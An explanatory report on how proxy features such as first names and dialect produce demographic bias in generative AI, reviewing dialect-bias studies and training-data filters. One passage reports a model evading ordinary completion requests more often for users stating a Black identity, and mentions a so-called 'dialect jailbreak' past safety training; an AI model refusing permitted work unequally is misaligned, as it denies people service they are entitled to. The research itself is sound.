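# Harmful bias and homogenization in generative AI: how proxy features in training data produce demographic bias

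## What proxies, emergent bias and homogenization mean

Generative AI models produce text, images, audio or video after training on very large collections of existing material. A model shows harmful bias when it treats some groups of people worse than others. It may portray a group in a demeaning way, work less well for its members, or contribute to worse decisions about them. Homogenization occurs when a model's outputs, or the decisions people make with its help, become more alike than the people and sources behind them.

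A model may respond differently to different groups even when the developer leaves race and sex out of the training data and the user leaves them out of the request, because other features of the input carry much of the same information. A first name often indicates gender, and a dialect can indicate race or region. These features are proxies, meaning that they predict group membership without being demographic labels themselves. Emergent bias is group-dependent behaviour that no one specified. It arises from correlations the model learned, often through proxies.

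### How a generative model is made

Developers build these models in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, gives the usual order as data collection and curation, pretraining, further training for particular purposes, integration into a product, and deployment. Companies rarely publish the details, but the Allen Institute for AI released the data and code for every step of building Olmo 3, its family of language models.

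Building a training set starts with collecting text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) started from 252.6 billion documents in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Group differences are already present at this stage, since people who publish little online contribute little text. *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (2023) lists unequal internet access, uneven digitization and geographic bias in data collection among the reasons some populations supply fewer examples.

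Filtering then removes most of what the crawl brought in. For Olmo 3, simple rules discarded spam, adult sites, repetitive pages and documents of unsuitable length, and a language classifier kept only documents with English text. About 15% survived. Removing duplicates cut the number again, from 38.7 billion to 9.7 billion. A quality classifier then scored each remaining document by its resemblance to good examples, which were instruction data, chat transcripts and forum explanations. The bad examples were a sample of general web text. The scores influenced how often a document appeared in training. In one example from Ettinger and colleagues, the lowest-scoring 40% of documents are dropped and the top 5% appear seven times each.

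Both filters can change the balance between groups. The effect is easy to see with a language filter. The web filter in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), for instance, keeps only documents that a classifier confidently identifies as English or Chinese. The effect is harder to see with a quality filter, which can give a low score to a writing style that is rare among the good examples, whatever the content and even if nobody intends it.

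In pretraining, the model processes the surviving text and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output. *Position* (2025) describes the aim as maximizing the probability of the next token (a word or part of a word) given the tokens before it. Image models learn by reconstructing pictures instead. The training objective does not distinguish grammatical patterns from social ones. If negative words follow one dialect more often than another in the training text, for whatever reason, a model that reproduces the difference will predict the text better than one that ignores it.

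Pretraining yields a base model, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as generally not yet suited to practical applications. Instruction tuning then trains it to follow requests and avoid unwanted answers. The model first trains on instructions paired with good responses. It then trains on preferences, where each instruction has one preferred and one rejected response, and training makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one. Some developers call only the first stage "instruction tuning" and the second "preference tuning". Many also train a separate reward model on the preferences and use its scores to steer the main model. The preference judgments come from people or other AI models, and any bias they have against a way of speaking can enter here, even if the pretraining data contained no such pattern.

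*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) finds that web scraping, quality filtering, instruction templates and the collection of preference data all tend to over-represent native English speakers from wealthy Western countries. If so, correcting this over-representation at one stage may leave it in place at the others, or a later stage may undo the correction.

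When people use a model, their wording, names and photographs can trigger associations it learned in training. Model output also becomes training data for later models, some of it by accident, as generated text spreads across the web, and much of it deliberately. After pretraining, Olmo 3 went through a shorter stage of 100 billion tokens, which its developers call midtraining. About 58% of those tokens came from sources they mark as synthetic, meaning wholly or partly produced by models. An older model's skews can pass to a newer one this way, and over several generations rare content may disappear altogether, which researchers call model collapse.

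### Why deleting the group label does not delete the bias

A feature of a text, such as a dialect marker, is a proxy for membership of a group if seeing the feature changes the probability of membership. In symbols, a feature M is a proxy for membership G if P(G | M) differs from P(G). M is a stronger proxy when the difference is larger.

Suppose that a group writes 20% of the texts in a training set. A marker appears in 60% of the group's texts and 2% of everyone else's, and a negative word appears in 10% of the group's texts and 5% of everyone else's. Within each group, the marker and the word are independent, so a text with the marker is no more likely to contain the word than a text from the same group without it. For 10,000 texts, the counts are as follows.

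| | Texts with the marker | Of these, with the word | Texts without the marker | Of these, with the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the group | 1,200 | 120 | 800 | 80 |
| Written by others | 160 | 8 | 7,840 | 392 |
| All texts | 1,360 | 128 (9.4%) | 8,640 | 472 (5.5%) |

Without the group label, only the bottom row is visible. A model that predicts these texts as well as possible will give the word a probability of 9.4% after the marker and 5.5% without it. Within each group, the marker is unrelated to the word. It predicts the word only because one group wrote 1,200 of the 1,360 marked texts (88%) but 9% of the unmarked ones.

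The same reasoning holds for other numbers. As long as the marker and the word, W, are independent within each group, the gap that remains after deletion is

[P(G | M) − P(G | not M)] × [P(W | G) − P(W | not G)].

The first bracket is the strength of the proxy, about 0.79, and the second is the original difference between the groups, five percentage points. Their product is just under four points, so about four fifths of the difference remains. Deleting the label changes neither bracket, and the gap disappears only if the marker stops predicting the group or the groups stop differing in their use of the word. Several proxies together can replace the missing label more fully than one. If a text also contained a second, independent marker with the same rates, the probability that it came from the group would be 99.6%, and the prediction would rise to almost exactly 10%.

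The word really is more common in marked texts, so the model's association is accurate for the collection as a whole. But the model applies this average to individuals, including the writers of the 160 marked texts who do not belong to the group. When a model judges or addresses a person, the frequency of a word in other people's writing may be a poor reason to treat that person differently.

Computer scientists studied this problem long before generative AI. They call the strategy of leaving out the group label "fairness through unawareness". *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) points out that this strategy can fail because an algorithm can infer a person's gender from their name. Deleting the more obvious proxies as well may not be enough. In experiments, *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness under Unawareness* (2023) found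 that a classifier could still predict the sensitive attribute after both the attribute and the features most closely correlated with it were removed. Removing them made the decision models less accurate, and leaving out gender and race did not make the models' results more equitable.

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) measured how much proxies contribute. It used classifiers, which sort cases into categories, on seven datasets covering subjects such as income, reoffending, employment and medical images. The classifiers made their predictions from every feature except the protected attribute. To gauge the combined strength of the proxies, the researchers trained a second classifier to guess the group from those same features. Its score is the probability that it ranks a random member of the group above a random non-member, so 0.5 is no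 better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The score for gender was 0.93 in the income data and 0.998 in chest X-rays, while the score for race in the reoffending data was only 0.69.

They then deliberately changed correct positive labels to negative ones for the disadvantaged group in the training data, and tested the classifiers on unaltered data. They mainly measured the gap between the groups in the share of truly positive cases that a classifier recognized. When they flipped all of the disadvantaged group's positive labels, the gap between men and women grew from 0.08 to 0.55 in the income data and from 0.01 to 0.48 in the X-rays. In the reoffending data, where the proxies were weak, the gap barely changed (0.17 to 0.15). Removing the strongest proxies from the income data one by one reduced the damage.

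They also found that, contrary to common opinion, removing the disadvantaged group entirely from the training data, with no false labels, made no statistically significant difference to the gap in five of eight comparisons. In one of the other three, the gap shrank. It would be rash to assume the same of generative models. A classifier can often apply what it learned from one group to another, but a language model that has seen little of a dialect has had little chance to learn it. The finding about proxies seems to transfer more easily. A language model's "labels" are the next words in text that people wrote. If those people wrote unfairly about a group, any proxy for the group gives the model a way to reproduce that unfairness.

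Proxies are harder to remove from a generative model's training data than from a loan model's. A bank can drop postcodes, but in generative training data the proxy may be part of the material the model has to learn from. Removing dialect from a text, for example, changes the text. There is also usually no demographic label to delete, because web pages seldom state the author's race or sex.

### Two meanings of "emergent bias"

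The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advises developers of generative AI to check training data for features that may stand in for group membership, such as dialect and image metadata, "or otherwise give rise to emergent bias". The advice appears in the generative AI volume (AI 600-1) of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024). It links proxies with emergent bias, which here arises from data during training.

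Emergent bias has an older meaning, from *Bias in Computer Systems* (Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, 1996), which divides bias by its origin. Pre-existing bias comes from society, through institutions or the attitudes of the people who design a system. Technical bias comes from technical constraints, as when a database of organ donors shows its results over several screens and so favours the patients on the first one. Emergent bias appears only once the finished system is in use, because knowledge or values have changed or because the users differ from those the designers expected. One example is a cash machine with long written instructions in a neighbourhood where many people cannot read.

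The same bias can be emergent under one meaning and not the other. Suppose a language model learns a prejudice from web text and shows it on the day of its release. This is emergent bias in the sense that fits NIST's usage, because no one specified it. Friedman and Nissenbaum would more naturally call it pre-existing bias, since it was in society before anyone built the model. Their definition of emergent bias can still apply to generative AI, for example when a company sells a model in a country whose languages its developers never tested.

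### What counts as harm

NIST treats bias and homogenization as one risk, "Harmful Bias or Homogenization", with three parts. The first is the amplification of historical, societal and systemic biases. The second is differences in performance between sub-groups or languages, possibly because of unrepresentative training data, that lead to discrimination, amplify bias or create false expectations about how well a system works. The third is "undesired homogeneity that skews system or model outputs", which may make the outputs wrong, lead to poorly founded decisions or amplify harmful biases.

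NIST also describes bias and homogenization as "mutually reinforcing". It notes that image generators underrepresent women, racial minorities and people with disabilities when asked for pictures of chief executives, doctors, lawyers or judges. If a generator draws nearly every judge as the same sort of man, its output is both biased and uniform, and if those pictures become training data, the next generator will learn from even fewer exceptions. Many products also build on a few underlying models, so a skew in one model can spread to all the products built on it. This explanation rests on plausible mechanisms rather than measurements, and the two problems can occur separately. A model might write every story in the same flat style without disadvantaging any group, or give varied answers to everyone but worse ones to some.

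NIST notes in a footnote that harm presumes a baseline that the AI system makes worse, and that people can reasonably disagree about the right baseline for disparities between groups. Suppose a writing assistant saves speakers of a prestige dialect an hour a day and everyone else ten minutes. Everyone is better off than with no assistant, but most users are worse off than they would be with equal service. NIST avoids this dispute by highlighting cases in which a person ends up worse off than with no AI system at all, which can happen when people wrongly trust a system to work equally well for every group. This cautious standard leaves out much of what fairness researchers study.

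Researchers usually distinguish three kinds of harm, which need different evidence. Representational harm occurs when a system depicts or refers to people in a negative, stereotyped or demeaning way because of their identity. Unequal performance means that the system works less well for some groups. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) calls this a quality-of-service harm and lists alienation and extra labour among its effects. Unequal decisions, or allocational harm, concern who receives a job, a loan or some other resource. The three often occur together. For example, a speech recognizer that misunderstands an accent performs unequally, and if an employer uses it to screen video applications, someone with that accent may also lose out on a job. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) observes that researchers rarely measure the real-world disparities that generated text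 causes. Performance is easier to test, and differences in performance could plausibly lead to later harm, but researchers need to check this for each use.

Researchers use matched-pair tests to find out whether a particular cue changes a model's behaviour. They prepare two inputs that are identical except for the cue and compare the outputs. The Winogender schemas, an early example mentioned by NIST, are pairs of sentences that differ only in the gender of a pronoun. They test whether a program identifies the person a pronoun refers to equally well in both versions. If it links "he" to a surgeon more reliably than "she", the pronoun must be responsible, because the sentences are otherwise identical. Generative models can produce a different answer to the same request each time, so testers need many pairs and repeated runs before they can compare averages.

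The cue in a pair can name a group, which tests for overt bias, or only imply it through a proxy, which tests for covert bias. Covert tests are harder to interpret because a proxy can have several associations. A first name may suggest class and age as well as gender, and a change of dialect may also change how formal a text seems. A difference in output therefore shows that the cue had an effect, but not which association produced it. The test also doesn't show whether the bias entered through the crawl, the filters or the raters. Researchers have to compare models from different stages of training or examine the data directly to find that out.

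## The same sentence in two English dialects

Dialect is a convenient proxy to study because researchers can change it while keeping the meaning of a sentence almost the same. Most studies compare African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety that many Black Americans speak, with Standard American English (SAE), the prestige variety of schools, offices and most edited text. Some researchers call AAE African American Vernacular English, or AAVE. AAE marks some distinctions that SAE expresses differently. For example, "She be drinking" means that she usually drinks, and "finna" means "about to."

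Much of the current work builds on *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), which examined whether language models judge writers of AAE and SAE differently when nobody mentions race.

### Matched guise probing

Matched guise probing adapts an experiment from sociolinguistics, the study of language in society. In the original experiment, listeners hear recordings in two dialects, the "guises", and rate the speakers' character. Listeners in such experiments recognize speakers of AAE as Black more often than chance and attach racial stereotypes to them, even without prior knowledge of their race. Matched guise probing replaces the listeners with a language model and the recordings with written text.

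The researchers started with 2,019 tweets in AAE and a translation of each into SAE. One tweet contains "they be feelin too real", and its translation has "they feel too real". They put each version into an unfinished sentence, such as "A person who says … tends to be", and gave it to the model. They used the model's next-word probabilities to measure how likely "lazy" or "intelligent" was after each version. They repeated this with nine wordings of the unfinished sentence, because small changes in wording can shift the probabilities unpredictably.

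For a word x, the association score is

q(x) = (1/n) × Σ log [P(x | aᵢ) / P(x | sᵢ)],

where aᵢ is the prompt with the i-th AAE text, sᵢ is the prompt with its SAE translation, and n is the number of pairs. If "lazy" has a probability of 2% after the AAE version and 1% after the SAE version, that pair contributes log 2, or about 0.69. If the probabilities are the other way round, it contributes −0.69. A positive average means that the model associates the word more with AAE. Words that are common everywhere gain no advantage, because their general frequency cancels out in the ratio.

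Hofmann and colleagues also ran a version with AAE and SAE tweets that were not translations of each other. They compared a word's average probability after the AAE tweets with its average probability after the SAE tweets. This version is less controlled, since people who write in different dialects may also write about different topics. But it is more realistic, since two job applicants are unlikely to post the same message in two dialects. The two versions gave mostly similar results, and the main results combine them.

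### Character, jobs and court verdicts

The team tested 12 versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The character test used adjectives from the Princeton Trilogy, a series of studies begun in 1933 in which Americans chose the traits they thought best described various ethnic groups. The five adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 associated most strongly with AAE were "dirty", "stupid", "rude", "ignorant" and "lazy". Three of these were also among the top five people chose for African Americans in 1933 and 1951. GPT-4's top five were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant".

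When the prompt named Black people instead, GPT-4's top five adjectives were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". The models' overt associations most closely resembled human stereotypes from 2012, while their covert associations most closely resembled those from 1933.

Hofmann and colleagues conclude that the covert stereotypes are more negative than any that experiments have recorded in people. This comparison needs some care because the two measures differ. People in the Princeton studies picked traits they thought typical of a group, while the score ranks words by how much their probability differs between two sets of texts. The top-ranked words may not be the ones the model gives the highest probability for either group. The contrast between overt and covert associations is more secure because the researchers calculated both in the same way.

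They then replaced the adjectives with 84 occupations. The average association with AAE was slightly negative (−0.046), so a text in AAE made the models less likely overall to name a job from the list. The jobs least associated with AAE included psychologist, professor and economist. Those most associated with it included cook, soldier, guard and several jobs in music and entertainment. Jobs more strongly associated with AAE tended to have lower prestige, and the association accounted for about 19% of the variation in prestige between jobs. For GPT-3.5, the relationship was weak and not statistically significant.

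In the court experiments, the prompt described a person who was either accused of an unspecified crime or guilty of first-degree murder. The only evidence was one of the tweets, which had nothing to do with a crime. The researchers compared the probabilities of "convicted" and "acquitted", or of "life" and "death", after correcting for how probable each word was without the tweet. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), a preprint of the study, gives the results for each model, along with those of a similar test where the options were a high and a low IQ.

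| | Convicted, AAE / SAE | Sentenced to death, AAE / SAE | Low IQ, AAE / SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67.3% / 63.6% | 39.4% / 29.2% | 58.7% / 53.7% |
| RoBERTa | 72.7% / 60.9% | 33.4% / 30.0% | 72.1% / 60.4% |
| T5 | not tested | 13.1% / 13.0% | 72.8% / 67.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.5% / 34.5% | 41.0% / 30.2% | 36.7% / 16.1% |
| GPT-4 | 49.8% / 35.3% | 10.5% / 6.2% | 94.5% / 83.0% |
| All | 68.7% / 62.1% | 27.7% / 22.8% | 67.0% / 60.3% |

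The gap in convictions was 8.5 percentage points with translated pairs and 2.7 with unrelated tweets, so it did not come from differences in topic. The gap in death sentences was 3.0 points with translated pairs and 8.5 with unrelated tweets. Two of the smaller model versions, RoBERTa base and T5 base, gave the death sentence more often for SAE.

No court decides a case on a single irrelevant tweet, so these figures don't predict how often a model would convict real defendants. The researchers left out other evidence because it would have obscured the effect of dialect. With a full case file, the effect could be much smaller.

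### Model size and human feedback

Larger models are usually better at processing AAE, so Hofmann and colleagues tested whether they are also less prejudiced against it. They measured stereotype strength, which is the average association score of the 1933 stereotypes minus the average score of the other adjectives. A score of zero means that the model associates AAE no more strongly with the stereotypes than with the other adjectives.

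In T5, the strength of the prejudice rose from 0.005 in the smallest version to 0.113 in the largest, and in RoBERTa from 0.118 to 0.166. GPT-2 barely changed (0.087 to 0.089), although its largest version has about 13 times as many parameters as its smallest. GPT-3.5, by far the largest model in this comparison, had the highest score at 0.187, but its training also differs from that of the others. Greater size clearly did not remove the prejudice, but the evidence that it makes the prejudice worse is less consistent.

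A comparison of GPT-3 with its successor, GPT-3.5, tested the effect of human feedback, because OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 on people's ratings of its answers. The strength of overt stereotypes fell from 0.135 to −0.119, so GPT-3.5 associated the old stereotypes with Black people less strongly than it associated other traits with them. The strength of covert stereotypes went from 0.153 to 0.187, but this difference was not statistically significant, so the test did not show that human feedback made covert bias worse. Human feedback widened the gap between overt and covert bias by reducing overt bias.

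Hofmann and colleagues think this happens because people recognize open racism more easily than prejudice against a dialect. Developers filter out open racism and train models against it, while common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat AAE and SAE alike. Other research finds that quality filters and reward models give lower scores to AAE text itself.

### Controls for non-standard text

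Hofmann and colleagues ran several controls, mostly on GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, to test whether models respond negatively to any English that departs from the standard. If they do, their responses to AAE would still be negative, but the cause would not be an association with Black speakers.

One comparison used short stories in Standard American English and versions in African American English (AAE), Appalachian English and Indian English. Average stereotype strength was 0.029 for AAE, 0.015 for Appalachian English and 0.006 for Indian English, which did not differ significantly from zero. Appalachian English shares features such as "ain't" with AAE, and Appalachians face some of the same stereotypes, so a weaker effect is unsurprising. Results varied by model. In RoBERTa, Indian English scored almost as high as AAE (0.046 against 0.053), and in T5 none of the three dialects had a significant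 effect.

As another control, the researchers introduced random errors into the SAE tweets, altering about a quarter of the words by inserting, deleting or replacing letters and whole words. The altered text was much harder for the models to predict than AAE, but it evoked the stereotypes only half as strongly (0.048 against 0.097). If unfamiliarity alone were responsible, it should have evoked them more strongly than AAE did. The remaining effect is still considerable, perhaps partly because some of the random errors, such as a missing "is", resemble AAE by chance.

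The tests of single features are more precise. All eight AAE features tested evoked the stereotypes to some degree, from 0.111 for the habitual "be" down to 0.013 for leaving the "-s" off a verb, as in "she sing". Sentences with three or more AAE features scored more than twice as high as sentences with one. "Finna" scored 0.070, and its Southern counterpart "fixin to" scored 0.033. "He am going", which is neither standard English nor AAE, had no effect (−0.005).

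Together, these controls make it unlikely that the models were reacting only to non-standard English. The models may still penalize unusual text in general, with a further penalty specific to AAE. The controls were run on the older models, and the relative sizes of the two penalties may be different in newer ones.

### Names and dialect in 19 newer models

In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models from nine organizations in the United States, Europe and China, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Annotation means labelling texts, for example as toxic or as written by a suitable job candidate. Researchers, content moderators and recruiters increasingly leave this work to language models. The models answered yes or no to questions about a text or its author. A gap is the difference between two groups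 in the share of "yes" answers.

The first experiment varied only the first name. Törnberg wrote 211 short self-introductions with lines such as "I enjoy quiet moments at home" and inserted into them 200 first names that are distinctively Arab, Asian, Black, Hispanic or White in the United States. Each pair of texts had one minority name and one White name of the same gender. The models gave about four million answers across 39 questions.

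The second experiment varied the dialect within 15 pairs of self-introductions and 20 pairs of short messages expressing frustration or confrontation. Törnberg wrote the AAE versions by applying a list of nine documented features, such as habitual "be", wherever the grammar allowed. The models received the texts in mixed batches without dialect labels and gave about 144,000 answers to 16 questions.

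The table compares the average gaps for some of the questions that appeared in both experiments.

| Question | AAE minus SAE | Black name minus White name |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −0.774 | −0.009 |
| Educated speaker | −0.688 | −0.020 |
| Hireable | −0.305 | +0.031 |
| Self-disciplined | −0.148 | −0.060 |
| Poor | +0.078 | +0.005 |

All 19 models rated the AAE writers as less hireable, and the difference was statistically significant in 14 of them. The average gap in intelligence ratings was −0.179, and 16 models rated the AAE writers lower. All 19 models also rated the AAE messages as angrier, and 18 rated them as more toxic.

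Names had the opposite effect on hireability. Every model favoured Arab names (+0.076 on average) and Black names over White ones, though no single model's result for Black names was significant. Asian names gained 0.030, and Hispanic names made no difference. Other judgements still followed stereotypes. The models tended to rate people with Black names as more aggressive, and people with Asian names as more intelligent but less confident.

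Törnberg calls the proposed explanation "asymmetric legibility". An auditor can easily see when a model scores the same text lower for "Lakisha" than for "Emily". Bias against a dialect is harder to find because someone first has to write the same text in two dialects. If developers train away the bias that auditors look for, hiring scores for names like "Lakisha" will improve, perhaps beyond parity, while bias against dialect goes uncorrected.

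The explanation fits the pattern and agrees with what Hofmann and colleagues found when they compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5. But Törnberg did not test the same models before and after tuning, so it remains a hypothesis. The two cues also differ in more than visibility, since a name is one word while the dialect changes grammar and spelling throughout a text. The AAE versions may contain more features per sentence than people normally use, and the earlier results on density suggest that this would enlarge the gap. It is therefore risky to draw strong conclusions from dialect having a larger effect than names. The strength of the cue does not as easily explain why hireability moves in opposite directions.

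### Whether "professional tone" measures bias

The study's largest gap, in professional tone, is also the easiest to dispute. Whether a text sounds professional depends on workplace expectations, and many American workplaces expect SAE. A model that labels an AAE text unprofessional may be reflecting this convention correctly, much as it would if it labeled a joke out of place in a legal contract. Törnberg replies that the penalty has no linguistic basis because AAE is fully rule-governed. That is true, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because professionalism is a social judgement rather than a linguistic one.

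The objection seems right about what the question measures. It probably applies to "educated speaker" too, because the average gap was only −0.061 when the models were asked whether the writer had attended university, compared with −0.688 for "educated speaker". Most of the larger gap seems to reflect how educated people are supposed to sound, and much less of it an estimate of the writer's schooling.

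An accurate description of a convention can still do harm when someone uses it to make a decision. If an employer screens applicants for "professional tone" when the job requires no formal writing, speakers of AAE lose out for no good reason. Hireability falls between the two kinds of question. A recruiter may care how an applicant writes, but Törnberg's prompts were about hireability in general, not about a job that depends on formal English.

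Other measures avoid the problem because intelligence, self-discipline, imprisonment and drug use are not matters of linguistic convention. The models rated AAE writers as less intelligent and less self-disciplined. Llama 4 Maverick, the most extreme model in the study, associated 22% of the AAE introductions with prison and none of the SAE ones. For drug use, the figures were 26.9% and 0.4%. The verdicts in Hofmann and colleagues' experiments show bias at least as clearly, since writing "they be feelin" is not evidence of a crime.

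A group average is a poor reason to judge an individual, even if dialect carries some statistical information about income or schooling because American society is unequal. That information would also do little to explain the models' verdicts.

Törnberg's newer results also lack a control for misspelt or otherwise non-standard text, so some of the gap in judged intelligence could be a penalty for any unusual English. Hofmann and colleagues ran such controls, but on models that are now several generations old. Running those controls on current models would help show how much of the gap is due to dialect itself.

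### Rating two texts side by side

Employers and moderators often want a ranking, and a model that ranks texts processes several at once. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this changes the result, using the same 2,019 pairs of tweets as Hofmann and colleagues. Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.0-mini rated each tweet, either alone or together with its other version, from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. The traits were six pairs of opposites, such as intelligence and stupidity.

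The researchers express the gap as Cohen's d, the average difference between the two ratings divided by the standard deviation of those differences. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. With single tweets, all three models already favoured SAE. The gap was between 0.59 and 0.69 for articulation and below 0.2 for determination. When the models received both versions together, most gaps grew, and DeepSeek-V3's average d rose by about 52%.

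"Articulation" and "sophistication" raise the same difficulty as professional tone because they are partly about style, and the prompts asked about the content of the tweet, not the person who wrote it. This objection applies less to intelligence and laziness. Presenting both tweets together did not consistently widen the gaps in other versions of Llama.

Kondapally and colleagues also labeled each tweet with its dialect. When both tweets were shown together, the labels increased the bias of DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.0-mini. They present this result as contrary to Hofmann and colleagues, who found overt associations to be more positive, but both findings could be true of the same model. Hofmann and colleagues named a race and gave the model no text to judge, whereas Kondapally and colleagues named a dialect that was already visible in the tweet, which may simply have drawn attention to it.

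As a remedy, the team trained Llama-3.1-8B further to give both versions of a tweet the score it had originally given the SAE version. They chose SAE as the reference because its scores were less negative, and they acknowledge the drawback of treating one dialect as the standard.

When the model rated single tweets, training reduced the gap for about half of the traits, including laziness and incoherence. It is unclear which other traits improved, because the paper's introduction and results give different lists. When the model saw both tweets together, the gap shrank for four traits and grew for eight, including intelligence and laziness. The target scores came from single ratings, so the model may have learned to correct those without learning a general rule. Prompting the model to be fair also helped, in some cases more than training did, but the results depended on the wording and varied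 between runs.

People who buy or check such a system may not see how it behaves when it ranks people if they test it with single texts. They also need to test the remedy when the system is ranking people.

### Dialect cues and stated identities

Dialect can affect the service users receive when they write to a chatbot, as well as how models judge someone else's text. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) compared users who state their identity with users who only imply it. They gave two open-weight models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, the beginnings of 2,219 Wikipedia sentences on gender, race, religion and politics, and asked for a short completion of each.

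In the stated version, the request began with a phrase such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive", with "White" or "Singaporean" in place of "Black" for the other groups. In the implied version, the request was written in AAE ("Yo, I'ma need some help wif this"), Singlish (the colloquial English of Singapore), or SAE, with no stated profile.

Gemma's refusal rate was 7.5 percentage points higher when the user claimed to be Black than when the user claimed to be White. Qwen never declined. Nearly all of Gemma's 1,743 refusals were evasions that left the request unanswered, such as asking for the full prompt, and only 38 cited a policy.

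Haq and Saldías call the low refusal rate for dialect users a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that dialect gets past the model's safety training. For AAE, though, the low rate seems to come from leaving out the stated profile rather than from the dialect. Gemma evaded the request 630 times when the prompt stated a Black profile, but without a profile it did so only 116 times for AAE and 95 times for SAE. Singlish had fewer evasions than SAE, at 16, but each dialect was tested with only one wording, so something else in the Singlish sentence could be the cause.

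They also found that answers to dialect users were more negative in tone. A classifier estimated how negatively each answer portrayed its subject, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers subtracted the score for the original Wikipedia text. The result was 0.006 higher for AAE than for SAE, and 0.016 higher for Singlish than for SAE. With stated profiles, the Black and Singaporean users received slightly less negative answers than the White user. These differences are small, and a more negative answer is not always worse. For example, users with stated minority profiles received vague references to former congressman Jesse Jackson Jr.'s legal trouble, whereas dialect users received answers that mentioned his conviction and prison sentence.

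The study gives some support to the idea that safety training changes how models respond to explicit mentions of identity. The change can be unhelpful, since a user who mentioned being Black received fewer answers. A developer who tests only with stated profiles would find this problem but miss bias triggered by dialect.

### Other dialects and typing style

AAE has received the most attention, but models also react to other ways of writing. As Kondapally and colleagues report, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* that models attach more negative traits to certain German dialects than to Standard German. This suggests that dialect bias is not purely an American problem and does not always involve race. Fleisig and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 informal messages from native speakers of ten varieties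 of English and found that the quality of replies differed between varieties, partly because the models understood some less well. Better comprehension might improve those replies, but the results of Hofmann and colleagues suggest that it would not remove the stereotypes.

Written tests also miss pronunciation, except where spelling reflects it, as in "feelin". Hofmann and colleagues note that matched guise probing could also work with speech models, which would let researchers study regional forms of AAE that look alike in writing. This is worth trying because, in earlier experiments, landlords in mostly white areas offered fewer viewings to callers who sounded Black or Chicano.

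Typing style can affect a model's answers even when a text is in standard English. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina et al., 2025) altered patients' messages to medical language models without changing the clinical facts, for example by adding typing errors and extra spaces or by making the wording more hesitant or more dramatic. The models' advice became less accurate and shifted towards recommending less care. Such features are weaker proxies for race than AAE is, but they can indicate limited English, little experience with computers or anxiety about health. The objection about convention does not apply here, because a misplaced space has no bearing on whether someone needs to see a doctor.

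## Filters and reward models that mark down dialect text

How developers select training text and score answers may partly explain why models judge writers of African American English (AAE) more harshly. A blog post in AAE, for example, has to pass the filters that clean a web crawl before a model can learn from it. Later in training, a reward model may give lower scores to answers written in AAE.

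### A list of banned words

The simplest filter is a blocklist. A well-documented example is the one used to build the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4. Its developers started from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl and discarded every page that contained even one word on a public list of obscene and offensive terms. The list originally kept such words out of a search engine's suggestions.

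*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version built without the blocklist. The list removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the text, presumably because longer pages are more likely to contain a listed word.

To find out whose English the blocklist removed, they used a classifier based on 60 million tweets and census data on race and ethnicity where the tweets came from. It estimates how likely a text is to be in AAE, Hispanic-aligned English, white-aligned English or another variety. The blocklist removed 42% of the documents classified as AAE and 32% of those classified as Hispanic-aligned, but only 6.2% of those classified as white-aligned.

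Much of what the filter removed was not obscene. When the researchers grouped 100,000 removed documents by vocabulary, only 31% fell into largely sexual groups. Other groups concerned medicine, law or politics. The filter was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation. In a sample that the researchers read, 22% of the removed pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were inoffensive or non-sexual, and several discussed subjects such as same-sex marriage.

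Blocklist filtering also doesn't account for who is speaking. The list includes a reclaimed slur that people find less offensive when a Black speaker uses it, so the filter can remove a friendly conversation as well as a racist rant. Dodge and colleagues recommend that developers stop using blocklists on web data.

### Classifiers that score quality

A post without any listed words may still fail a quality classifier, which responds to style and subject as well as to single words. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) used OpenAI's published description to rebuild the classifier it used for GPT-3. The good examples were 80 million words each from Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit, and the bad examples were 240 million words of Common Crawl text. The classifier uses the words and word pairs in a new document to estimate the probability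 that the document belongs with the good examples.

The researchers then scored 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools and matched the schools to census data. Articles from schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas received higher scores. With the other factors held constant, the average score was about one percentage point higher where the share of adults with a degree was 17 points higher, or where home values were twice as high.

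These effects are modest, and all the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. In an additional analysis, the share of Black students had no significant effect. The study is good evidence of bias by class and place, but it does not test dialect, and student journalists probably write mostly in standard English.

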